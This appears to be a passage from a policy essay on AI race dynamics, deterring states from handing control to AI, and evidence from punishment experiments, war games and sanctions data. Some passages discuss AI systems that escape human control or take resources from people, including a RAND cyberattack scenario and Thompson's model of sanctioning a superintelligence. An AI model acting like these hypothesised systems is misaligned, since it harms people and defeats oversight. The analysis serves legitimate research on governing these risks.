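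If the chance of disaster rises to 60%, cutting corners against a careful rival brings an expected payoff of only 4, so a team that trusts its rival to be careful will be careful too. But if both cut corners, each still expects 2, which is better than being careful and getting nothing, so a team that doesn't trust its rival will race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Much of the argument about AI races is about which of these two games states are playing.

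Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, so a firm's decision to race doesn't prove that it expects to gain from AGI.

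*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) changes what the loser gets by extending the 2013 model to firms that promise to share the winner's profits. In that model's terms, sharing lowers enmity because losing hurts less. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from a scenario with three companies and an 18-month sprint. The chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, or about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These figures are assumptions, not forecasts. In every case reported, removing the contest for the prize before changing anything else closes most of the gap between racing and coordination. A coalition might therefore achieve more by guaranteeing the losers a share than by threatening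 the winner, though a winner with a decisive lead could refuse to hand it over.

### How likely must victory be before defection pays?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines when two great powers would keep an agreement to restrain AI development. The hardware in the title is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses.

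In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power. If one power cheats, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out, and both race. Winning the race is worth U(W), and losing it is worth 0. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, also worth 0, and P(W|D) is the chance that the power that cheated first goes on to win. The agreement is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

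Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 10% for P(doom). At those values, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. That chance should be close to 50% if the other side notices at once, but slower detection raises it.

The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If U(W) is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, though a 33% chance of catastrophe would bring it back to about 75%. If the chance of catastrophe is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), which is a third when U(W) is 1.5, cheating doesn't pay even for a certain winner. (The published text gives this limit as 1/U(W), which does not follow from the inequality.)

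A power that is ahead may not want to join. With the suggested values, a leader that has an 80% chance of winning gets 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08 by racing and 1 by signing. Aarne and Petrie point out that the weaker side could offer concessions. In this example, a treaty that gave the leader 8% more than an equal deal would be enough.

Stronger enforcement also makes it harder to respond to cheating. Chips that block forbidden work make cheating more difficult, but a state that finds a way round the block can race while its rivals' chips still hold them back. If the parties only monitor each other, both still have unrestricted chips and can respond quickly.

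Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI, so losing should be worth more than 0. If losing is worth 0.3, the threshold falls from 74% to about 68%. Their model also has no third parties that could punish a state for cheating.

The two-state game from the previous section makes it possible to add punishment. Each state gets 3 a year while both keep people in charge. If a state gives next year's payoff 0.9 times the weight of this year's, the agreement is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to it. A defector gets 5 in the first year. Suppose that it then has a decisive lead with probability q and gets 5 in every later year. Otherwise the other state punishes it and it gets 1 a year. All the later years together count for nine times as much as the first, so defecting is worth

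5 + 9 × [5q + 1 × (1 − q)] = 14 + 36q

That is more than 30 when q is above 4/9, or about 0.44. If a decisive lead is worth 10 a year instead of 5, defecting is worth 14 + 81q and becomes the better choice when q is above 16/81, or about 0.2.

Patience helps sustain cooperation much less here than in the ordinary repeated game. Raising the weight a state puts on next year from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the two thresholds only to 0.49 and 0.22, because a more patient state cares more about both winning forever and being punished forever.

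Harsher sanctions have a larger effect. If the coalition can make a failed defector lose 2 a year instead of gaining 1, the lower threshold doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Fear of catastrophe also helps. With the original punishment and a decisive lead worth 10, the threshold rises to 0.27 if defection has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that makes every later payoff 0, and to about 0.5 if that chance is 50%.

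For a handover of control, q is probably lower than in a development race, because the gains build up slowly. But the danger of immediate catastrophe is also lower, so a defector that expects to pull ahead has less to fear.

### Few leaders with honest advisers

Tom Davidson makes the case that coordination is feasible in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He assumes that researchers have solved alignment and asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would then lose power. Like Christiano and Shulman, he argues that few states and companies lead in AI, that governments can regulate the companies, and that truthful AI advisers could warn the leaders and help them reach agreements. He adds that the leaders deal with one another repeatedly, so cooperation can be stable, and that a gradual process would give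 them time to understand it and respond.

He also doubts that the pressure to give up control would be very strong. In the worst case, he suggests, leaders could sit in a bunker while their AI delegates competed ferociously, then take charge of whatever the delegates had won. His guess is that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. (He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI.)

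Davidson then made the strongest case he could for the opposing view. He imagined about 20 frontier companies, several geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular markets. Many people prefer AI systems that play down the long-term danger. Some still want the truth and warn the others, who dismiss the warnings as attacks on their status. Those who object to the new systems also use them less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, and it undermines his assumptions that there are few actors and that they will listen to honest advisers.

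A fast shift of power is a more serious problem for his case because it could make cooperation fail even between two well-informed leaders. Suppose an honest adviser tells a president that handing military research to AI would give the country a 50% chance of a permanent lead worth 10 a year. In the two-state game, the president should then break the agreement, so honest advice about the odds is not enough to preserve it. The adviser could prevent the break by showing that a catastrophe was likely, or by helping to design inspections that would catch the plan early.

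Researchers disagree about how quickly power could shift. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster until one state has a decisive advantage. They also report the doubts of Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Sceptics add that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

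If power does shift fast, the states falling behind have reason to act before it is too late, and Rendall and colleagues note that states in this position have started preventive wars. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make war less likely. But dismissing it would also mean that nobody organizes sanctions while they could still work.

Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for the slow handover he was writing about. It is weaker if a state starts by handing over AI research or weapons production, because that could itself produce the decisive lead.

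### Is the race less attractive than it looks?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions that people use to justify a race to superintelligence: that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. They argue that the same assumptions make the race a mistake. Rivals who saw the project as a threat to their existence might attack it. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and the sudden jump in ability that a decisive advantage requires would make losing control more likely. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

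Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. (Their table has these two numbers the wrong way round.) On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will. This is why they say verification does not have to be perfect. But the threshold depends on the payoff for racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to see at least a 50% chance that its rival will hold back, and if it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

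Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar position in steps. They start with the race as its supporters might see it, a prisoner's dilemma, and change the payoffs as they add arguments. The last column here shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice.

| After taking into account | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Trust needed |
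|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | none is enough |
| the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | none is enough |
| doubts about a decisive lead | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | certainty |
| the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

The dangers of racing include nuclear war and too little time for safety research. One reason to doubt a decisive lead is that current security can't stop a capable state from stealing a model. A state might also need AI many steps ahead of its rival's to dominate that rival.

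Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers to show only an order of preference, so the 33% is not an estimate. Still, the table shows that their case depends heavily on the final step. The extra value of cooperation changes the result, and states will get that value only if the cooperation works. Without it, the dangers of a race and the doubts about winning it do not make restraint the better choice for a state even slightly unsure of its rival.

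A state that holds back may find that its rival races anyway. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, but that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, arguing that no state can be certain of this and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the race as a game in which each side wants to act first, to explain why the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that the result could be a global catastrophe.

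Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the United States should build a lead and use part of it to work on safety. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Rendall and colleagues object that his plan requires China not to attack while it falls behind, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a war without doing more damage than the United States can bear. The plan also requires the United States to care enough about safety to slow down once it is ahead.

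People who oppose the race disagree about how much punishment an agreement would need. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understand the danger, fear of conflict may be enough to enforce it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations. If the lone racer's gain is as uncertain as it seems, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's assumption is safer.

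These arguments do not apply well to a handover of control. Katzke and Futerman expect limits on superintelligence to be workable because a project to build it would be separate from ordinary AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. They expect controls on AI in general to fail for the opposite reasons, and a handover would happen through ordinary AI used across offices and armies. A state that automates its bureaucracy is also less likely to provoke a war or suddenly lose control than one that races to build superintelligence, so it has less reason to see its actions as self-defeating.

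### Sanctions against an AI system

In all these models the offender is a firm or a state, but after a handover AI systems may make the decisions that a coalition wants to influence. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks whether people could deter such a system directly. His example is an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals the zinc, the humans can accept the loss or spend resources to take it back and punish the AI, for instance by limiting its electricity and computing power.

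The AI does best by stealing unpunished and worst by stealing and being punished, so it will buy the zinc if it expects punishment. Whether it should expect punishment depends on how much the humans would lose from the theft and from imposing the sanction. If they would lose 10 from the theft and 6 from the sanction, they will impose the sanction, and the AI, expecting this, will buy the zinc. If they would lose 12 from the sanction, they will let the theft go, and the AI will steal. The AI's indifference to people does not change this result, because it responds to the threat only as a possible loss to itself.

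Many small thefts could go unpunished for the same reason, if each does less harm than a sanction would. A handover makes this worse, because people's threat to switch off a system becomes less believable as more of them depend on it. Cutting off an AI system that chooses a company's suppliers is a nuisance, but cutting off one that runs the power grid could do more harm than almost any theft it might commit.

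Thompson accepts that sanctions fail altogether against an AI much stronger than any government, but argues that other things might still restrain it. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, a patient AI will take only part of what they produce, so that they stay. Suppose it could either take 10 this year and, because people then leave, only 2 in each later year, or take 6 every year while they stay. It will choose 6 every year if it values each year at least half as much as the one before. Even an AI with no rivals might prefer to tax people indefinitely, much as a dictator does. All this assumes that people keep producing something the AI wants, and that it can't do better by using their land and energy itself.

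The timing of a coalition's sanctions matters. A government that is still in charge can respond by taking decisions back from its AI systems. One that has lost control might want to comply and be unable to, in which case sanctions would hurt its citizens without changing what the systems do. The coalition would then have to threaten to withhold something the AI systems themselves need, and be willing to accept its own losses from doing so.

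## Laboratory experiments and war games on punishment

In most of the models so far, a player punishes a defector only if it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so, which is why ten governments that all want sanctions could all decline to join. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by giving them money that they can spend to penalize one another.

### People who punish and gain nothing by it

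In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor got back only 0.4. Each student earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if no one contributed, but a student always earned most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did.

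The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also punish. In those rounds they saw what each member had contributed and could pay to reduce that member's earnings. A 10% cut cost the punisher one token and a 100% cut cost 30. Everyone knew when the last round would come. A selfish student would not punish in the last round, since nothing came after it, and by the same reasoning would not punish in any earlier round. The option to punish should therefore have made no difference. These are the average contributions, out of 20:

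| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The further a student's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more heavily the others punished that student. In the fixed groups, 89% of punishments led the offender to contribute more in the next round.

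When groups changed every round, students who paid to punish a group member mostly helped strangers, who would be grouped with that member later. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which no two students were grouped together twice, and the students punished just as heavily, even in the last round. Fehr and Gächter think the motive is anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine having contributed about 16 each with two group members, then running into a fourth member who had contributed 2. The students rated their anger at 5.7 out of 7 on average. When the first three had contributed only about 5 each, the average fell to 3.8.

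If governments react in the same way, second-order free riding is less of a problem than the theory suggests, because an angry state may impose sanctions without working out whether doing so serves its interests. But participants' anger depended on how much the others had given up. A coalition whose members had already automated half their ministries might feel little anger at a state that had automated all of its own.

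Punishment also lowered earnings at first. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. The fixed groups were better off with punishment from the fourth round, but the changing groups only from the ninth. By the last round, the gains were about 20% for the fixed groups and 10% for the changing groups. The students had to carry out some punishments before the threat became believable, and a coalition would probably have to do the same.

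### When the offender can hit back

Fehr and Gächter's students had no direct way to retaliate. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which students could pay to punish whoever had just punished them. About a quarter of punishments led to retaliation. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did with no punishment.

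In an earlier version of the study, Nikiforakis's *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), the average contribution in fixed groups was 3.5 tokens without punishment, 14.8 when students could punish without fear of retaliation, and 8.4 when those punished could retaliate. The 8.4 average overstates how well cooperation held up, because contributions started at around 12 and had fallen to about 3 by the final round. In groups that changed every round, the averages were 3.6, 10.4 and 5.0. (The paper prints 3.8 for the last of these, which doesn't match the averages it gives for each session.) A single free rider could be enough to ruin a group. In one group, three students contributed all 20 tokens for most of the game while the fourth never gave more than 13, and from the seventh round the three cut their contributions sharply.

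The 8.4 comes from only six groups and the 14.8 from three others, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Nikiforakis suspected that the danger is greater outside the laboratory, because real free riders are often stronger than the cooperators. He also pointed out that everyone benefits from a punishment, but only the punisher suffers the retaliation. As an example, he cited other countries' reluctance to penalize those that stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

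However, Nikiforakis's students could not talk to or recognize one another from one round to the next, and governments can do both. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* describes a similar game in which players kept the same label throughout. Contributions and earnings were higher when the players could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate. A coalition that plans its sanctions together therefore has better prospects than the 2008 result suggests, provided its members can also share the losses when the offender retaliates against one of them.

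### Punishing the cooperators

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran nearly the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Students everywhere punished free riders to a broadly similar extent. But in some cities they were about as harsh towards people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. The more a city's students did this, the less they cooperated. These are the average contributions in nine of the cities:

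| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. In Boston the increase of 8.7 tokens was worth about 5.2 tokens a round to each student, before subtracting what they lost through punishment. In Athens punishment left the students poorer, because contributions did not rise and every token spent on punishment cost the group four tokens in total.

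Revenge is the most likely explanation for why students punished cooperators. Students did not know who had punished them, but the high contributors were the obvious suspects. Those who were punished in one round spent more on punishing cooperators in the next. Students punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

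The link between weak courts and revenge is a bad sign for a coalition, because states have no police force above them and a great power can ignore an international court. States may therefore behave more like the students in Athens than those in Boston, though results from sixteen groups of students can't show that weak courts cause the revenge. An offender under sanctions might retaliate against the most scrupulous members of the coalition, assuming they had organized the sanctions.

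### Avoiding a catastrophe when nobody knows where it starts

In the experiments described so far, each extra token did the same amount of good. A handover of control may instead have a point after which people cannot take decisions back. Scott Barrett, whose models of treaties predicted small or shallow agreements, studied this kind of danger with Astrid Dannenberg in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They had 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten, without telling them that it was about the climate.

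Each student had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 in reserve. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the group's ten members. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made individual pledges, but none of these were binding and the students had no way to punish each other.

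When the students knew that they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss (anywhere from €10 to €20), all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups failed, and 16 of them bought too few chips to have any chance of reaching it. They had pledged slightly more than the groups that knew the threshold, but bought about half that amount.

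The incentives explain the collapse. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine members buy 15 chips each. Your 15 chips cost you €6, and without them you lose €15, so you buy them. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to you, and also pays you €0.05. You won't spend €1 to gain €0.20, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group. The cheap chips alone can take the group only to 100, which leaves it no chance of avoiding disaster. Each student would have gone home with €30 if all ten had bought every chip, and with €16 if none had bought any.

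By the same arithmetic, a student gains from buying an expensive chip only if the range of uncertainty is less than about 16 chips wide. A follow-up study, Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested narrower ranges. According to Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, no group succeeded when the range was 100, 30 or 20 chips wide, but 40% of groups did when it was 10 chips wide.

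Hurlstone and colleagues ran a longer game, with 240 people in groups of six who contributed over ten rounds. When players knew that they needed $120, 90% of groups raised it. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% raised $120. Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed this range. The share that raised $120 was 40% when the warning put the threshold between $84 and $156, and 70% when it put the threshold between $108 and $132. With ten groups in each condition, even the larger improvement could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the more precise warning raised the $132 that would have made them safe, or $22 per player.

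Nobody knows which step in handing control to AI would be irreversible, and no scientist could narrow it down as precisely as the warnings in these games did. A government that automates one more ministry can tell itself that this step is probably not the irreversible one, and it will usually be right. The results also suggest that researchers who want states to cooperate should spend less time studying how bad a loss of control would be and more time studying where it begins. But this applies only to governments that already agree that losing control would be very bad. The students all knew they would lose at least €10, whereas some governments may expect to gain from a handover.

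A treaty could replace the unknown threshold with an agreed line, but crossing that line would not itself cause a disaster, so fear of disaster alone would not make states respect it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend restricting trade with countries that stay out of the treaty, which can make joining worthwhile wherever the real threshold lies.

### How far students resemble governments

The experiments are good evidence about the effect of changing a rule. In Fehr and Gächter's study, the same students contributed far more when they could punish, which is hard to explain if people care only about their own earnings. But the stakes were small. The students went home with about $34 on average, including a $12.50 fee for turning up. Spending a few tokens in anger is easier than banning chip sales to a large customer. A government that does that has to deal with objections from its exporters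 and its finance ministry, and may have to keep the ban going for years after the anger has faded.

The students also had advantages that a coalition would lack. As soon as each round ended, a computer showed them exactly what everyone had contributed, so they never had to argue about who was guilty. All members of a group had the same power to punish, and nobody could gain a decisive lead and escape punishment for good. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well punishment would work against a handover.

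The discouraging results may carry over better to governments. The reasoning about thresholds depends only on how much a contributor gives up relative to the harm the contribution prevents, not on the size of the sums. A government also has more reason than a student to fear retaliation.

### War games about AI

War games put similar decisions to people who know how governments work. The research organization RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which the players discuss a crisis and recommend a response to the US president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran six times. In it, China decides to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A US company then announces that it has reached AGI first and asks the government for help.

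Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to obstruct its program or speed up the American one. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead favored more aggressive action. This fits the race models, in which a decisive lead makes restraint less attractive.

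RAND ran another scenario four times, with 10 to 16 players in each two-hour session, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in a companion volume. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack hit the United States, and the players did not learn until the second half that an AI system that had escaped human control was behind it. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or such an AI system. A coalition would face the same difficulty in choosing a response if an automated ministry did something harmful and its government denied having ordered it.

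Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a larger set of exercises, which involved 119 people, including senior government officials, in ten sessions. The exercises dealt with the misuse of AI to create a virus, so they provide little evidence about rivalry between states.

None of these exercises tested a coalition. The players in the China and cyberattack scenarios all advised the American side, so no other state could join them in imposing sanctions, and no offender could give in or retaliate. Another game, Intelligence Rising, has separate teams for rival powers. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The American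 team was trying to hold back a rival, not enforce an agreement, but the episode shows that players may impose a severe penalty early and without allies.

As the moderator's ruling shows, the organizers decide what each move leads to, so a war game can show what experienced people would consider doing but not whether it would work. The players also lose nothing when they impose a sanction. RAND uses its exercises mainly to find out what information and plans a government would want in a crisis, and intends to look for trends only after many more runs. To test a coalition, the organizers would need teams for several states, a way to hand over control in secret, and sanctions that required the teams imposing them to give up something they valued. They would also need to run the game many times, with and without inspections, to learn whether inspections made a difference.

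## Statistical studies of economic sanctions

Governments have imposed economic sanctions on one another hundreds of times since the First World War, often at some expense to themselves. Researchers have collected these cases to find out how often sanctions change what a government does. They call the country that imposes sanctions the "sender" and the country it wants to influence the "target".

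### Scoring a success

The best-known collection of sanctions cases, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, dates from the 1980s. Its third edition covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) wrote a short history of each case, drawing on earlier scholarship and newspapers, and scored the case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a successful case needs at least a 3 on both.

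South Africa scored 4 for the end of apartheid and 3 for the contribution of sanctions. Multiplied together, these give 12, which counts as a success. Haiti also scored 4 for the fall of its military ruler, but sanctions had set off a flight of refugees to the United States and scored only 1 for their contribution. The product, 4, counts as a failure.

Some cases had more than one goal or target, so the 174 cases yield 204 results:

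| What the sender wanted | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change, such as a prisoner's release | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| A new regime or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| A weaker military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All goals | 204 | 70 | 34% |

A demand that a government take decisions back from AI systems would probably belong in the row for other major changes. Even in that row, a "success" may mean only that the sender got part of what it wanted and that sanctions helped.

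### Forty successes or five

The second edition had reported a similar success rate, with 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape (1997) reviewed all 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* and accepted five as successes.

| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Rhodesia, where a guerrilla war ended white rule |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 | The Arab oil embargo of 1973 |
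| It was a trade dispute | 6 | A quarrel between the United States and Chile over copper prices |
| The evidence does not settle it | 3 | Lesotho, which South Africa raided as well as blockaded |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | South Korea, which cancelled a nuclear reprocessing plant |

That is a success rate of less than 5%, or 6% after Pape removes 30 cases that he thinks don't belong in the data.

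Most of the disagreement is about how to treat cases where force was also used or threatened. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions contributed substantially to the outcome. Pape credits sanctions only if nothing else explains the concession better. In 1956, for instance, Britain and France gave up their attempt to seize the Suez Canal while under economic pressure from the United States. Hufbauer and colleagues counted this as a success for sanctions in their 1990 edition, but Pape attributes the retreat to a Soviet threat of nuclear attack.

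Pape's test is more relevant to a coalition that would rely on trade measures alone. It may be too strict for a coalition that would also use diplomacy and military threats, since sanctions could then be useful without being decisive. Kimberly Elliott, one of the original team, defended the study, and Pape held to his conclusion in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. But Elliott also warns, in *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, that the data rest on qualitative judgements and that the cases differ greatly and are difficult to generalize from.

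Three of Pape's five successes concerned trivial matters, such as where Canada put its embassy in Israel. The South Korean case is closer to what an AI coalition would attempt, in that the United States and Canada stopped a friendly country from buying a dangerous technology it did not yet have.

### Threats that leave no sanction to count

Both counts consist mainly of sanctions that governments imposed, so they can miss many cases in which the threat alone worked. Suppose that 100 governments are tempted by a forbidden practice and know that sanctions will follow if they adopt it. Eighty decide against it because they depend on the sender. The other 20 go ahead, and sanctions make two of them stop. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 10%, although the policy has stopped 82 of the 100 governments.

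Statistical studies of economic sanctions face a selection problem, because the governments that end up being sanctioned are the ones that knew about the threat of sanctions and went ahead anyway.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers threats as well as imposed sanctions. Of its 1,412 cases, 567 never got beyond a threat. If a negotiated settlement counts as a success, 262 of those threats (46%) succeeded, compared with 314 of the 845 imposed sanctions (37%). So nearly half of all the successes came before any sanctions began.

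The overall success rate also depends heavily on the definition of success. It is 27% if only a full or partial concession by the target counts and every unresolved case is a failure, and 56% if settlements also count and cases without a known outcome are left out. Trade disputes, which Pape excludes, make up 48% of the cases. In another 71 cases, the United States threatened countries that would not exempt Americans from prosecution by the International Criminal Court. Governments may well concede on such matters much more readily than they would give up an automated army.

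Even these data leave out most cases in which the threat of sanctions quietly deterred a government. The United States has laws that threaten sanctions against any country that tests a nuclear weapon or sponsors terrorism, but Morgan and colleagues include such a standing threat only once a country has triggered it. Their data therefore omit any government that the law keeps from ever considering a nuclear test.

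In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller looked for countries that the threat of sanctions had deterred. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made American threats to sanction nuclear weapons programmes much more believable. Miller found that countries dependent on the United States for trade, aid or protection were then deterred from starting such programmes. The regimes that still started them were mostly isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them. The sanctions that Washington imposed had a low success rate partly because the threat had already deterred the countries with more to lose.

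This is the most encouraging statistical result for a coalition against handovers, but it applies only if the threat is in place before governments commit themselves and if they depend on whoever is making it. A nuclear weapons programme also starts with a deliberate decision, when a leader can weigh the threat of sanctions, whereas a gradual handover may not. A coalition could address this by threatening sanctions for particular steps, such as letting an AI system order an attack.

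### More senders, or a better organized group

Hufbauer and colleagues rated the international cooperation in each sanctions case from 1 to 4, and successes and failures both averaged 2.1. When the goal was modest, the failures had slightly more cooperation. Successes had more cooperation only when the goal was harder. Among attempts to force other major changes of policy, successes averaged 2.5 and failures 1.8.

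The data on threats look better for coalitions. Counting only concessions by the target as success, Morgan and colleagues found that sanctions by several countries succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for sanctions by one country.

*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) may explain the difference. It takes 18 factors that earlier researchers had linked to success and runs a regression with every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all, on an earlier version of the same data, to see which results hold regardless of which other factors are included. Only two factors were reliably linked to success for both threatened and imposed sanctions: severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution. The number of senders had no consistent effect.

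An older reanalysis, Drury's *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (1998), similarly found that cooperation among senders lowered the chance of success when no international organization took part. Hufbauer and colleagues suggest that large groups can do badly because winning over reluctant allies takes time and may require weakening the sanctions. An international organization can make sanctions easier to organize and more legitimate. It might also reduce the second-order free riding that defeats coalitions in the models, by making it harder for members to drop out.

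These are correlations, however. Institutions may take up the cases in which governments already agree, and those might have gone well without them.

Pape's result on costs is also uncertain, because he had only five successes to work with. He found no significant link between the target's losses and the success of sanctions, but he could hardly have detected one unless it was very strong. He also points to Iraq, which lost 48% of its output for five years without giving in. Heavier costs probably help, but some governments will probably bear almost any cost.

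### Third states that keep trading

Another country can reduce a target's losses by replacing lost trade or aid. Hufbauer and colleagues recorded such help in 11% of successes and 23% of failures. Sanctions succeeded in about 20% of cases with such help and 38% of cases without it. Cases with help lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for the rest. The researchers note that help can prolong sanctions, but long-lasting sanctions also give other countries more time to step in.

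Many of the helpers in that study were motivated by political rivalry, as the Soviet Union was when it supported Cuba. Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) draws attention to countries that help sanctioned states for money. He found that these countries are often US allies, whose firms can count on the United States to be slow to punish them. Traders in Dubai, for example, supplied Iran for years while the United Arab Emirates remained a close American partner. Traders can also earn more by breaking sanctions when the sanctions work better. A coalition therefore cannot expect friendly governments to stay out of the target's market just because they share its aims.

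The sender can threaten these countries with secondary sanctions. In 2007, Hufbauer and colleagues thought that American attempts to coerce allies this way had been costly and had never worked. But Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, describes a later, limited success. When the United States and the European Union tightened sanctions on Iran in 2011 and 2012, they targeted payments to its central bank instead of the ships carrying its oil, which discouraged much of the world from doing business there. This let senders reach traders in countries that had imposed no sanctions, as long as those traders needed Western banks.

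### Russia since 2022

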